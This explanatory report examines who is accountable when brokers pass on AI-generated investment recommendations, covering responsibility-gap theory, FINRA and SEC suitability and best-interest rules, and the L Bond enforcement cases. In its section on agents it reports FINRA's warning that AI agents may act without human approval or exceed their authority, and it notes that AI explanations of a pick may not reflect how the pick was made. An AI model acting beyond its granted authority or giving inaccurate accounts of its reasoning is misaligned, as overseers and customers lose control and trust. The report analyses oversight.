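# Who Is Accountable When a Human Passes On an AI System's Decision: Evidence from Investment-Advice Rules

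## Who is involved and what each can be held to

A human-fronted deployment is an AI system whose decisions or recommendations reach the affected person through a human who presents, approves or signs them. For example, a broker may read out an investment pick that software generated, or a doctor at an insurance company may sign a denial that software proposed. These arrangements raise the question of who is accountable, meaning who must explain a decision and, if it was made wrongly, bear a sanction or pay for the harm. Brokers and advisers passed on the conclusions of research departments, and later of computer models, long before they had AI tools, so regulators have had decades to work out who is accountable when those conclusions lose customers money.

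An AI deployment can involve four parties. The developer builds or sells the tool. The firm uses it in its business. The front person, usually an employee or agent of the firm, presents or approves the tool's output. The customer acts on that output and bears the result. Some deployments have fewer parties. A firm that writes its own software has no separate developer to blame, and a robo-adviser (an investment adviser whose advice comes mainly from software) may have no front person.

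Suppose a 68-year-old retiree has $200,000 in savings. A licensed broker recommends putting $80,000 of it into a corporate bond because an AI tool, which the broker's firm bought from a software company, recommended the bond for this customer. The bond is illiquid, so the retiree cannot easily sell it before it matures. The issuer defaults, and the retiree gets back only a quarter of the money, losing $60,000, or 30 percent of their savings.

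The broker can point out that the firm chose the tool, told its brokers to use it and gave them no way to see why it ranks one bond above another. The firm can answer that the tool only makes suggestions and that it employs licensed people to judge whether a recommendation fits the customer. The developer can also point out that it never dealt with the retiree. It sold software to a professional firm, which decided what products the tool could pick from, and the sales contract may well leave the final judgment to the user. All three can then blame the retiree, who, on the broker's recommendation, signed a form accepting the risk.

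These people may all be telling the truth. Each account describes a real part of how the recommendation came about, so the dispute is hard to settle by finding out more facts. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong, since careful advice sometimes loses money.

### Nobody answers, or the wrong person does

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an action only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, so the operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This division of responsibility fails for a learning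 machine, which changes its own rules while in use. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's operator could have predicted this. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control to take on responsibility fairly.

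The retiree's case resembles Matthias's responsibility gap in that the developer could not foresee this recommendation to this customer, and the broker could not see inside the tool. But the broker stood between the tool and the harm, and Matthias considered the possibility of such a person only in a footnote. The footnote is about software that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. A human expert could be required to verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias dismissed this as a "trivial solution" because developers made the software for places with no expert, and nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it.

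That last step has not held up well. Firms now routinely supply both the software and the person, because the software saves the person work. Whether an accountability gap opens when a person passes on the software's recommendation therefore depends on what that person can check. A broker can see from the output alone that buying a recommended bond would lock up 40 percent of a retiree's savings. But if the model underestimated the chance of default, the broker might have had no practical way to catch the mistake. So the broker could meet the control condition for one flaw in the recommendation and not for another.

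Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which matters more for brokers than for elevators. The law can make someone pay without finding that they controlled what happened. For example, employers ordinarily pay for their employees' negligence at work. Where no one is at fault, Matthias observes, society often spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. No such arrangement covers an ordinary investment loss, so if no one is held liable in the retiree's case, the retiree bears the full $60,000 loss.

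The opposite failure is to hold the person who had the least control accountable. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

Elish's clearest case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed abruptly to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. French investigators described several causes, including the feedback that the aircraft's systems gave the crew, but American headlines focused on the pilots. US regulation also makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's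 operation, however much of the flying the computer does. Elish found a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was off while that software drove. Yet within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

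Elish chose these few accidents to illustrate an idea, and says explicitly that the subject is public perception of blame, not legal liability. Elish also uses a counterexample to show the idea's limits. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A bad bond recommendation is similar, because the loss may surface years after the sale, when investigators have time to look beyond the broker. Brokers also have more time to act than pilots do. The Air France crew had a little over four minutes from the first sensor failure to impact, whereas a broker can usually put off a recommendation until the next day. The term "crumple zone" therefore fits a broker whose firm allowed five minutes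 per customer better than one who had a week to read about the bond and did not.

Both failures can happen in the same case. A broker who takes all the blame may be punished by losing the job but have no money to repay the retiree's $60,000 loss.

### Who regulates investment advice in the United States

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, has authority over both broker-dealers and investment advisers. It shares regulation of broker-dealers with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private not-for-profit body that the SEC oversees. FINRA writes rules for its member firms, examines them, disciplines them and registers the people who work for them. It has no comparable role for investment advisers, whom the SEC or state regulators supervise directly.

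A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. Its customers deal with registered representatives, who have traditionally earned commissions on what the customers buy. An investment adviser is a firm or person paid for the advice itself, often with an annual percentage of the client's assets. At the end of 2025, 16,544 SEC-registered advisers managed $176.8 trillion, according to InvestmentNews' *RIA industry hits record highs across the board in 2025* (2026).

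A customer may be unable to tell a broker from an investment adviser. FINRA (2026) counted 639,723 registered representatives in 2025, and 331,802 of them were also registered on the investment adviser side. More than half can therefore act under either set of rules, depending on the account and the service. The representative in the retiree's case was acting as a broker.

### Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty

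Suitability is the older of the two standards that apply to brokers. It requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation fits the customer, given facts such as age, finances and risk tolerance. A recommendation can be suitable even if a cheaper or safer product would have done the same job. In the retiree's case, the likely dispute would be whether a hard-to-sell investment belongs in a 68-year-old's savings, and whether it should make up 40 percent of them. The duty applies only when the broker recommends buying, selling, holding or following a strategy, so it does not cover a broker who merely carries out an order that the customer thought of alone.

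Since the SEC's Regulation Best Interest took effect in 2020, brokers have had to act in their retail customers' best interest when making recommendations. The rule forbids brokers to put their own interests ahead of the customer's and sets a higher standard for the reasoning behind a recommendation. In a 2023 bulletin, *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations*, SEC staff explained that the broker must understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, as well as the particular customer. The broker then needs a reasonable basis, after considering reasonably available alternatives, to conclude that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. The broker must always consider cost, although the cheapest product is not automatically the right one. The staff also wrote that brokers should start comparing alternatives early, not after deciding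 what to recommend, which is awkward for a broker whose work begins with a single recommendation from a tool.

Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty over the whole relationship. In practice, this duty differs from the brokers' standard mainly in how long it lasts. A broker's best-interest obligation covers only the recommendation unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account. An adviser with a continuing relationship must generally keep the client's profile up to date and adjust the advice as circumstances change. If the retiree had hired an adviser to manage the $200,000, the dispute would also cover what the adviser did as the issuer's finances worsened. For the advice itself, SEC staff think that the two standards "generally yield substantially similar results" for retail investors. Both use an objective test based on what was reasonable when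 the customer got the advice, so the later default does not by itself prove a breach.

### Sanctions, claims and licences

A duty makes someone accountable only if there is a way to enforce it, and in US investment advice there are three.

Regulators can bring cases, and both the SEC and FINRA can impose fines, order wrongdoers to give up profits, and order restitution (money paid back to the people harmed). *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. Both figures continued a decline. About two-thirds of the standalone actions the SEC filed in fiscal 2025 involved individuals, according to another law firm, Davis Polk. That figure includes people who ran Ponzi schemes as well as people who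 passed on somebody else's bad advice, so it is weak evidence that front persons in particular are held responsible.

This route can end in a penalty without compensating the retiree. In 2024, FINRA ordered $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits and $24.0 million in restitution, according to its *Key Statistics*. It gives priority to restitution where it can get it, but it decides which cases to bring and may not bring one over a single $60,000 loss. FINRA can also discipline only its member firms and the people associated with them, which ordinarily excludes a developer that only sells software to a broker-dealer.

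The customer can also bring a claim. A claim against a broker usually goes to arbitration, a private hearing before one or three arbitrators whose decision courts rarely overturn. Firms often make customers agree to arbitrate when they open an account. Even without such an agreement, a customer can require a FINRA member firm and its representatives to arbitrate a dispute that arises from their business. The retiree could not use that rule to bring the developer into arbitration and would have to sue it in court, probably without having had a contract with it.

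Customers in these proceedings regularly bring claims against the firm as well as the broker. FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics* for the first nine months of 2026 list negligence in 1,015 customer cases and failure to supervise, a complaint about how a firm oversees its people, in 929. Suitability appears in 604 cases and breach of Regulation Best Interest in 445, up from 130 in the same months of 2022. One case can include several of these complaints.

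Of the 10,393 customer arbitration cases that ended between 2021 and 2025, the parties settled 71 percent and arbitrators decided 13 percent, according to FINRA's (2026) request for comment on its arbitration rules. Customers won damages in 29 percent of the decided cases, and in 43 percent of the 734 cases that went through a hearing on the merits. Customers recover money more often than these rates suggest, because the vast majority of settlements pay them something, according to FINRA's *Resolution and Results for Customers*. But a settlement normally ends a case without a finding of fault, so in about seven cases out of ten no arbitrator rules on how responsibility divides between the broker and the firm, or on what part software played.

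Some customers who win in arbitration are never paid. According to FINRA, 15 of the 61 awards of damages that arbitrators made to customers in 2024 were still unpaid in December 2025. Those 15 awards made up 37 percent of the money awarded that year, compared with 20 to 25 percent in the previous four years. One award of about $13.5 million accounts for most of the unpaid amount from 2024. Most unpaid awards are against firms or individuals who have already left the brokerage industry, so FINRA has little power over them.

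The third route is loss of the licence. Brokers cannot deal with customers without FINRA registration, so a suspension stops them from working as brokers and a bar can end their careers. FINRA suspends those who fail to pay an arbitration award, unless they have a defence such as bankruptcy, and it also suspends or bars people for misconduct. In 2024 FINRA barred 182 individuals and suspended 354, while it expelled four firms and suspended four. Based on the 2024 headcounts in InvestmentNews' *FINRA snapshot shows concentration in largest firms, coastal states*, it barred roughly one representative in 3,500 and expelled a larger share of firms, roughly one in 800. The software company that sold the tool to the retiree's broker-dealer has no registration to lose, so it could keep selling the tool to other firms even if FINRA barred the broker.

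## The suitability rule and brokers who rely on software

FINRA cannot discipline a company that only sells software to a broker-dealer, so its suitability rule, Rule 2111, requires the broker and the broker's firm to understand what they recommend. Since June 2020 the rule has not applied where Regulation Best Interest does, so it does not cover the retiree's bond. It still governs recommendations to companies, charities, pension funds and other customers who are not individuals investing for themselves or their families. FINRA developed its early guidance on software under Rule 2111, and the care obligation in Regulation Best Interest also requires a broker to understand the investment.

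Suppose the retiree is also the treasurer of a small charity. The broker recommends that the charity put $80,000 of its $200,000 reserve into the same bond, again because the tool picked it. Rule 2111 applies to that recommendation in full.

### What the rule requires

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* contains three duties, and they bind both the firm and the individual broker.

Reasonable-basis suitability concerns the investment itself. The broker must do enough research to have good grounds for believing that the recommendation suits at least some investors. Complex, risky or unfamiliar products require more research. The research must give the broker an understanding of the product's potential risks and rewards. Recommending a product without that understanding violates the rule, even if the investor loses no money.

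Customer-specific suitability concerns whether an investment suits the particular customer. The broker must try to find out the customer's age, other investments, finances, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The broker may skip one only with a specific, documented reason to think it is irrelevant. The broker still has to ask when the charity will need its reserve, even if the tool has no field for that information.

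Quantitative suitability concerns a series of trades that may each be reasonable but are excessive together. Suppose the tool suggests small trades that cost the charity $24,000 over a year in which its reserve averages $200,000. The reserve would have to grow by 12 percent just to cover the cost of trading. A broker who judges each suggestion separately would miss that the total is excessive.

Neither the firm nor the broker can disclaim these duties, even if the charity signs a form accepting the risk. The rule relaxes the customer-specific duty for institutional accounts, which include banks, insurers and anyone with at least $50 million in assets. This applies only if the broker reasonably believes that the institution can evaluate the risks independently and the institution confirms that it is using its own judgment. Even then, the broker must understand the product.

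### Salesmen who passed on other people's claims

Brokers were blaming their sources long before they had software. In *Walker v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1967), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered the case of Walker, a salesman who had sold a stock by reading from sales literature. The hearing examiner found that he had accepted whatever literature arrived without trying to analyze it. The court held that a salesman cannot avoid his duty to the public by "blindly relying on his employer's brochures". A broker who reads out picks from a tool that the firm supplied is in much the same position.

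The better-known case is the Second Circuit's *Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1969). Five salesmen had recommended shares in U.S. Sonics, a small electronics company that had lost money since its founding and was insolvent when they sold its stock. One of them, Gladstone, heard about Sonics from a former sales manager at his previous firm, who gave him a supposedly confidential 14-page report that predicted a bright future for the company. The report named no source and contained no financial statements. Gladstone met the company's president, who confirmed most of the report. Gladstone then told customers that the stock would double or triple.

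The court held that a salesman "may not rely blindly upon the issuer" for information about a company. By recommending a stock, the salesman implies that he has made a reasonable investigation and that the recommendation rests on it. How much he must investigate varies, with more required for smaller, newer companies. If he lacks essential information, he must tell the customer so and explain the risks this creates.

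The salesmen in *Hanly* knew about the company's poor finances and did not tell their customers, which is worse than relying blindly on the company, so they would probably have lost under a weaker rule too. *Walker* is closer to the case of a broker who passes on a pick in good faith. In an earlier case, the same court had approved a stricter duty to investigate for salesmen in boiler rooms, which are high-pressure telephone sales operations, than for those at legitimate firms. *Hanly* matters mainly because it applied a strict standard to salesmen outside boiler rooms.

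The sanctions fell mostly on the individuals. The SEC barred four of the five salesmen from the industry and the fifth for 60 days. It censured their firm for poor supervision and let it withdraw its registration. The sanctions did not repay the customers, who had not sued the salesmen. The Second Circuit noted that courts might apply the standard less rigidly in a suit for damages, so *Hanly* is stronger authority for barring a broker than for making anyone compensate the charity.

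### When software output counts as a recommendation

These suitability duties begin only when someone makes a recommendation. By 2001, online brokerage had made it unclear whether a web page or an automated email counted as a recommendation. NASD Regulation, the regulatory arm of NASD (which later became part of FINRA), addressed the question in *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001).

Under the notice, the test for a recommendation is whether a customer would reasonably view the message as a "call to action", meaning a suggestion to make a trade. The answer depends on the message's content, context and presentation, and the firm's intent is not decisive. The more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

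A search tool that lets customers screen all listed stocks by their own criteria generally falls outside the definition, unless the firm has programmed it to favor certain securities. A tool that takes a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and returns a list of specific securities to buy generally falls within it, as does software that tracks customers' online activity and then sends them investment suggestions. A suggested mix of 60 percent stocks, 20 percent bonds and 20 percent cash does not trigger the duty by itself, but it can when the firm follows it with a list of securities that would achieve the mix.

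A broker who passes on general information can also turn it into a recommendation by adding a comment. A firm that sends a customer a research report on request may have no suitability duty, but the analysis changes if the broker adds a note saying the customer should act on it. A broker cannot avoid the duty by forwarding a tailored list of bonds without comment, because the list is probably already a recommendation. NASD Regulation told firms to review unrequested messages about securities in the same way whether an employee or a computer program decided to send them.

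The notice gave no bright-line test, and FINRA still does not define "recommendation." Whether a communication counts as one depends on the facts and circumstances. That uncertainty matters mostly for software that communicates with customers directly. A broker who tells the charity's treasurer to buy a particular bond is clearly making a recommendation.

### The 2016 review of digital advice tools

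FINRA's *Report on Digital Investment Advice*, published in March 2016, covers tools that customers use themselves and tools that brokers use to prepare advice. FINRA reviewed a selection of these tools and spoke to financial firms, software vendors and foreign regulators. It concluded that the suitability rule still binds a representative who uses a tool to develop a recommendation, and that the tool's output cannot replace what the representative needs to know about the investment and the customer.

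One comparison in the report shows why a broker should know something about the tool's method. The research firm Cerulli Associates compared what seven customer-facing tools would recommend to the same imaginary 27-year-old saving for retirement. The recommended share in stocks ranged from 51 to 90 percent. If stocks fell by 40 percent and everything else held its value, the portfolio with the least in stocks would lose about 20 percent and the one with the most would lose 36 percent. The comparison does not show which tool was right, and several answers may have been reasonable. But a broker whose firm supplies only one tool sees only that tool's answer, with no sign that other tools would give different ones.

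FINRA advised firms to check a tool before anyone uses it by assessing whether its method suits the task, understanding what data goes in, and testing whether the output matches what the firm expects. Once the tool is in use, firms should keep testing its output, check that its models still make sense as markets change, and name the people responsible for supervising it. FINRA also said a firm should be able to answer whether it can explain to regulators how the tool works, whether anyone gets an alert when the output looks abnormal, and whether the tool considers how much of a customer's money would go into one security. The last question applies directly to a bond that takes up 40 percent of a charity's reserve.

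A broker can catch some errors more easily than the software can. Tax-loss harvesting software, for example, sells investments that have lost value so that the customer can set the losses against taxable gains. If a married customer and spouse have several accounts and the software has access to only one, it may generate losses that the couple cannot use, but a broker can ask about the other accounts. FINRA found that customer-facing tools profiled customers using between four and twelve questions, and that some firms averaged contradictory answers. It called averaging a poor practice because it can put customers in portfolios riskier than they can tolerate. A broker could instead ask the customer which answer was right.

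Firms differed widely in how they controlled their brokers' tools. One firm limited most of its representatives to two tools, which its compliance and technology staff had vetted and which it tested daily. Another let representatives add tools it had never reviewed, which FINRA said raised concerns about whether the firm could supervise them adequately.

FINRA also asked whether firms review recommendations that are inconsistent with the tool's output. Such a review could catch a broker who ignores a sound warning to earn a commission. But if a firm reviews only those recommendations, a broker can avoid scrutiny by always agreeing with the tool, which encourages rubber-stamping. A firm that wants independent judgment from its brokers would also have to review some recommendations that match the tool's output.

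The report created no new legal requirements. FINRA could discipline a firm for skipping these tests only by showing that the firm broke an existing rule, most likely the supervision rule.

### Supervision and tools from outside vendors

Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed to make its people comply with the law and with FINRA's rules. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision. In the bond dispute, the firm argued in its defence that the tool only makes suggestions and that licensed people judge them. Under Rule 3110, the firm also has to show that it had a reasonable system for overseeing those people, including how they used the tool.

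FINRA's rules apply equally to AI tools that a firm builds and those it gets from a vendor, according to *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), FINRA's guidance on generative AI. They also apply to AI features in products the firm already has, so an update to its customer-records software could add a tool that needs review. A contract might require the vendor to reimburse the firm for losses, but the firm would still have to answer to FINRA.

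Like the 2016 report, the notice creates no new requirements. FINRA intends its rules to be "technology neutral", and firms should evaluate a generative AI tool before they deploy it. If a firm uses AI for supervision, such as reviewing its brokers' emails, its procedures should cover the model's accuracy and reliability and the integrity of its data. This approach keeps new technology from going unregulated, but each firm has to work out how existing rules apply to it. Firms that find a rule ambiguous can ask FINRA for an interpretation.

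A vendor may refuse to reveal how its model works, and a small broker-dealer has little power to insist. The firm can still test the model's output on sample customers or decline to buy it. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA recommended initial and ongoing due diligence on vendors of critical systems. Its immediate concern was cyberattacks and outages, since one vendor's failure can affect many firms. A faulty recommendation model bought by many firms would spread its errors in the same way.

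### Generative AI and agents

FINRA found for the 2026 report that member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them. A summary can affect a recommendation even when the software doesn't pick the investment. If a broker researches the bond by reading an AI summary of the issuer's accounts, and the summary leaves out a warning about the issuer's debts, the broker may believe in good faith that the research is done. The principle in *Walker* fits this case well, because a summary is also literature that somebody else prepared.

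Brokers may also use AI tools without their firm's knowledge. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's client update, advises firms to reduce this unsupervised use by training staff and giving them approved tools.

The 2026 report was also FINRA's first to discuss the risks of AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. FINRA warned that an agent might act without human approval or exceed the authority its user meant to give it. It also warned that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace or explain.

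FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The figure counts each firm once, regardless of how many brokers or customers it has, and does not show how many firms use AI to develop recommendations.

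FINRA suggested safeguards for agents, including narrow access to the firm's systems, detailed logs of what the agent does, and clear authority to shut it down. It also suggested keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. An agent under these limits could research the bond and draft a recommendation, but a person would have to place the order. An agent that a customer connects to a brokerage account is a different case, because the customer gives the approval. Logs would help investigators establish what the agent read and produced, but they may not show why it recommended one bond over another.

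### Understanding a pick that nobody can trace

Under Rule 2111, a broker must understand the risks and rewards of the recommended security or strategy, but not necessarily how the idea arose. A broker can therefore meet this requirement even if nobody can inspect how a model reached its pick. Gladstone was free to hear about Sonics from an acquaintance, as long as he then investigated it properly. A broker can treat the tool's pick as a tip in the same way, by reading the bond's terms and the issuer's accounts, comparing the bond with others and considering the charity's needs. If that work gives the broker good reason to recommend the bond, the tool's hidden reasoning does not matter much.

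This solution fails when the model's own estimate is the reason to buy. Suppose the tool chose the bond because it put the chance of default at 2 percent, when the true chance was 20 percent. A default would cost the charity $60,000, so its expected loss from default was $12,000, not $1,200. The broker can learn from the documents that the bond is hard to sell and that a default could cost most of the money, but not how likely a default is. If the bond pays 9 percent when safe bonds pay 4, though, other investors probably think default is a serious possibility. A broker who cannot say why the tool is right and those investors are wrong has only the tool to rely on. On a strict reading, Rule 2111 then forbids the recommendation.

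That reading would also block good picks in which the model had found something that other investors missed, and finding such things is a main reason to buy a model. A firm might answer that a good track record is a reasonable basis even without an explanation, much as doctors prescribe drugs that work in trials for reasons nobody fully understands. If the tool had rated 1,000 past bonds at a 2 percent chance of default and about 20 had defaulted, that would be evidence in its favor. But defaults cluster in recessions, so a record from good years is a poor guide to bad ones, and a major update to the model makes the record even less reliable. The 2016 report supports testing outputs, but it also says firms should be able to explain how a tool works. A model that performs well but that nobody can explain would meet only the first of these expectations.

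The argument from track records matters most when the broker recommends a strategy of following the model's trades. The broker cannot study a single bond instead, because the model will choose the investments later. To understand the strategy's risks, the broker would need to know at least how the model behaved in past downturns, what it may buy and how much it can put into one position. The firm is more likely than the broker to have this information, so it would have to share it when training brokers.

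Asking a generative AI tool to explain its pick does not solve the problem either, because the explanation may be fluent without describing how the model reached its answer. It has the same weakness as the anonymous report on Sonics, and the broker would have to check its claims against the issuer's accounts. Telling the charity that nobody knows why the tool chose the bond would not be enough. *Hanly* requires that kind of candor under the antifraud laws, but Rule 2111 bars a broker who lacks the necessary understanding from making the recommendation at all.

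This checking takes time that the tool was supposed to save. If a tool produces one recommendation a month for each of a broker's 300 customers, and each takes half an hour to check, the broker needs 150 hours a month, nearly a full-time job. The firm can reduce this by researching each product once and teaching its brokers what it found, so that they only have to check whether the product suits each customer. If the firm instead allows three minutes per recommendation, the broker may still be breaking Rule 2111, and FINRA would also have good reason to ask whether the firm's supervision met Rule 3110.

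## Regulation Best Interest and the brokers who sold L Bonds

When the broker recommends the bond to the retiree rather than to the charity, Regulation Best Interest applies instead of Rule 2111. The regulation also covers wealthy individuals, as SEC staff confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020).

### What binds the broker and what binds only the firm

The rule requires both the firm and the individual broker to act in the customer's best interest. They satisfy this general obligation by meeting four more specific ones, according to eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the government's online copy of the rule.

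The disclosure obligation requires brokers to tell the customer in writing about fees, conflicts of interest and any material limits on what they may recommend. The care obligation requires reasonable diligence, care and skill. Its three parts closely follow the suitability duties, but it also explicitly requires the broker to understand what the investment costs.

The conflict of interest obligation requires firms to have written policies for identifying conflicts and either disclosing or eliminating them. Under these policies, firms must also reduce any incentive for brokers to put themselves or the firm ahead of the customer, and eliminate time-limited sales contests and quotas for particular securities. The compliance obligation requires written policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the whole rule. Both obligations also require firms to enforce their policies, so a firm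 that writes good policies but ignores them breaks both.

The disclosure and care obligations apply to both the firm and the individual broker, but the other two apply only to the firm. The retiree's broker therefore has to understand the bond, but only the firm has to make sure its pay and procedures don't push brokers into selling it.

When the SEC adopted the rule in *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), it said that a violation does not require scienter, which roughly means an intent to deceive. A broker who sincerely trusted the tool can therefore still break the rule. As with Rule 2111, the customer cannot waive this protection.

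### The firm's approved list

Many firms review investments centrally and give their brokers a list of approved ones. In their 2023 bulletin, SEC staff said that a broker cannot rely solely on that review to understand an investment. The firm should generally give its brokers enough information and training, but each broker remains responsible for "personally understanding" the investment before recommending it.

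The bulletin has no legal force, but its answer follows fairly directly from the rule, which puts the care obligation on the individual broker as well as the firm. The word "solely" still allows a broker to start from the firm's research without repeating all of it. How much more the broker has to do depends on the investment, and the staff expect "heightened scrutiny" of complex or risky products.

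Having only a short list of products to offer does not excuse a bad recommendation. If even the most appropriate product on the list is wrong for the customer, the broker should not recommend anything from it.

### Western International Securities

L Bonds were corporate bonds issued by GWG Holdings, a Dallas company. Until 2018 GWG bought life insurance policies from people who no longer wanted them, paid the premiums and collected the money when the insured person died. After a series of deals with the company Beneficient in 2018 and 2019, it switched to providing cash to people who owned hard-to-sell assets. The prospectus for the June 2020 bonds warned that they carried high risk, that no market existed for reselling them, and that they suited only people with "substantial financial resources" and no need for the money. The bonds had no credit rating and paid between 5.5 and 8.5 percent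 interest.

GWG missed its bond payments in January 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in April. Two months later the SEC sued Western International Securities, a broker-dealer in California, and five of its brokers. Ropes & Gray (2022), a law firm, called the suit the agency's first case over the rule's best interest standard. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that Western's brokers sold about $13.3 million of L Bonds to retail customers between July 2020 and April 2021. Western said it believed it had complied, according to ThinkAdvisor's *In First Reg BI Action, SEC Hits BD* (2022). The case settled without a trial, so the details below are the SEC's allegations.

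Western's chief compliance officer reviewed the June 2020 bonds before adding them to the approved list. The review included an outside company's due-diligence report, with a detailed analysis of the risks. The compliance officer did not share the report with the brokers, their supervisors or the rest of the compliance staff. Western required its brokers to take an online course on L Bonds, but it accepted a course on an earlier issue. Four of the five brokers had taken only the earlier course, from before GWG changed its business.

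Two of the five still thought GWG was investing in life insurance. A third, Patrick Egan, knew that the prospectus described the bonds as high risk but disregarded the warning. He also assumed Beneficient was profitable, although it had lost $167 million in 2019. The brokers could have found all of this in the prospectus or in the public filings it referred to. The missing report would have made their work easier, but they could have learned that the bonds were dangerous without it.

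Steven Graham, a broker, recommended L Bonds to a 79-year-old retired truck driver with an income of $35,000. The customer put $100,000 into them, a third of his liquid net worth. Graham's written reason was that the customer wanted more interest than the 0.05 percent his bank paid. The SEC pointed out that many other investments would also have paid more than that.

Western's supervisors approved such sales after checking that the forms were complete and that the bonds did not exceed 10 percent of the customer's net worth. The truck driver's purchase was exactly 10 percent. The compliance department then checked for missing documents and signatures, and for an explanation if the purchase exceeded the limit. It did not examine whether the investment was in the customer's best interest. Another of Graham's customers reported a net worth of $250,000, learned that he would need more to buy as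 many bonds as he wanted, and then said he also had $800,000 in gold. Graham did not check this claim, and Western did not follow its own procedure for questioning such an increase.

Western received a commission of 3.25 to 5 percent on each sale and passed about 85 to 90 percent of it to the broker. The five brokers together sold about $2.1 million of the bonds and earned about $70,000, with individual earnings between roughly $5,400 and $32,400. Western received about $187,000 in commissions and fees from L Bond sales after the rule took effect.

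All six defendants settled in July 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations, and accepted permanent injunctions against breaking the rule. The SEC (2024) announced that Western would pay a $160,000 penalty and give up the $34,468 it had kept from the five brokers' sales. Each broker agreed to pay a $12,500 penalty and give up the commissions. Stradley Ronon's *Reg BI Enforcement Cases Accelerate* (2024) puts the commissions with interest at between $5,808 and $31,699 per broker, and Western's interest at $2,000. The $12,500 penalty was more than twice what Egan had earned from L Bonds and less than half of what Graham had earned.

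Western settled two other matters the same week, both of which the law firm Greenberg Traurig distinguishes from the L Bond case. In one, the SEC fined Western $140,000 over a former representative's options day-trading strategy. In the other, FINRA fined Western $475,000 and ordered more than $1 million in restitution for failing to supervise actively traded accounts.

### Emerson Equity and Tony Barouti

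In August 2025 the SEC settled with Emerson Equity, another California broker-dealer, and Tony Barouti, one of its brokers. They were probably the largest sellers of L Bonds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC claims California broker-dealer and advisor, biggest sellers of GWG bonds* (2025), and Emerson had also managed the bonds' distribution to other dealers. Given both roles, Emerson could hardly claim that it knew little about the product.

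Both cases concerned the same ten sales, worth about $1 million in all. Most of the customers were at or near retirement age, and they put between 16 and 72 percent of their liquid net worth into the bonds. The SEC's *In the Matter of Tony Barouti* (2025) found that Barouti generally filled in customers' suitability questionnaires himself during a call or meeting, then sent them to the customers to sign. The ten questionnaires listed more than ten years' experience in every type of investment on the form, including derivatives and venture capital. At least four of the customers had very little experience and did not know what those products were.

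The SEC's *In the Matter of Emerson Equity, LLC* (2025) also covers the firm's procedures, which restated the rule in general terms without telling brokers how to evaluate a customer's profile. Western, which had a similar problem, had copied much of its policy from an SEC guide for small firms.

Barouti agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and $62,641 in commissions and interest. Emerson agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty and $5,041 in surrendered profits and interest. The SEC censured both but suspended neither. If all of this money reached the ten customers, they would recover about 22 percent of what they had put into the bonds. The SEC set up a fund to distribute Emerson's payment to harmed investors, but left open whether it would distribute Barouti's. Barouti also agreed that bankruptcy courts could treat the findings as true, which makes it harder for him to have the debt discharged.

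### Replacing the approved list with an AI tool

These cases involved people, forms and an approved list, not AI, so applying them to an AI tool is an inference from the rule and the SEC's charges. Suppose Western had used an AI tool to match investments to customers, and the tool had picked L Bonds for the retired truck driver.

Graham would still have had to understand the bonds himself, because he would still have recommended them. The staff's answer about approved lists is about relying on other people at the firm, which does not quite describe using a vendor's software. But the care obligation has no exception for software, and it would be odd if a broker could rely more on a tool than on a compliance officer who had read about the bond.

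However, the firm's approval of a tool would mean less than a compliance officer's decision to add a bond to a list, because the officer has reviewed that bond. The firm would have reviewed how the tool tends to choose, perhaps by testing it on sample customers, and might never have looked at GWG. Someone would still have to research the bond. The firm could solve this by letting the tool pick only from products it had already reviewed, but it would then have to tell customers about any material limit this placed on recommendations.

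The tool would also seem to do more of the broker's job than an approved list does. With a list, the broker still has to work out which customers should buy a product. The tool selects both the bond and the customer, so a broker could pass on its pick without thinking about either. The rule would still require the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that L Bonds were in the truck driver's best interest, and the tool's match doesn't explain why a 79-year-old should lock up a third of his liquid wealth.

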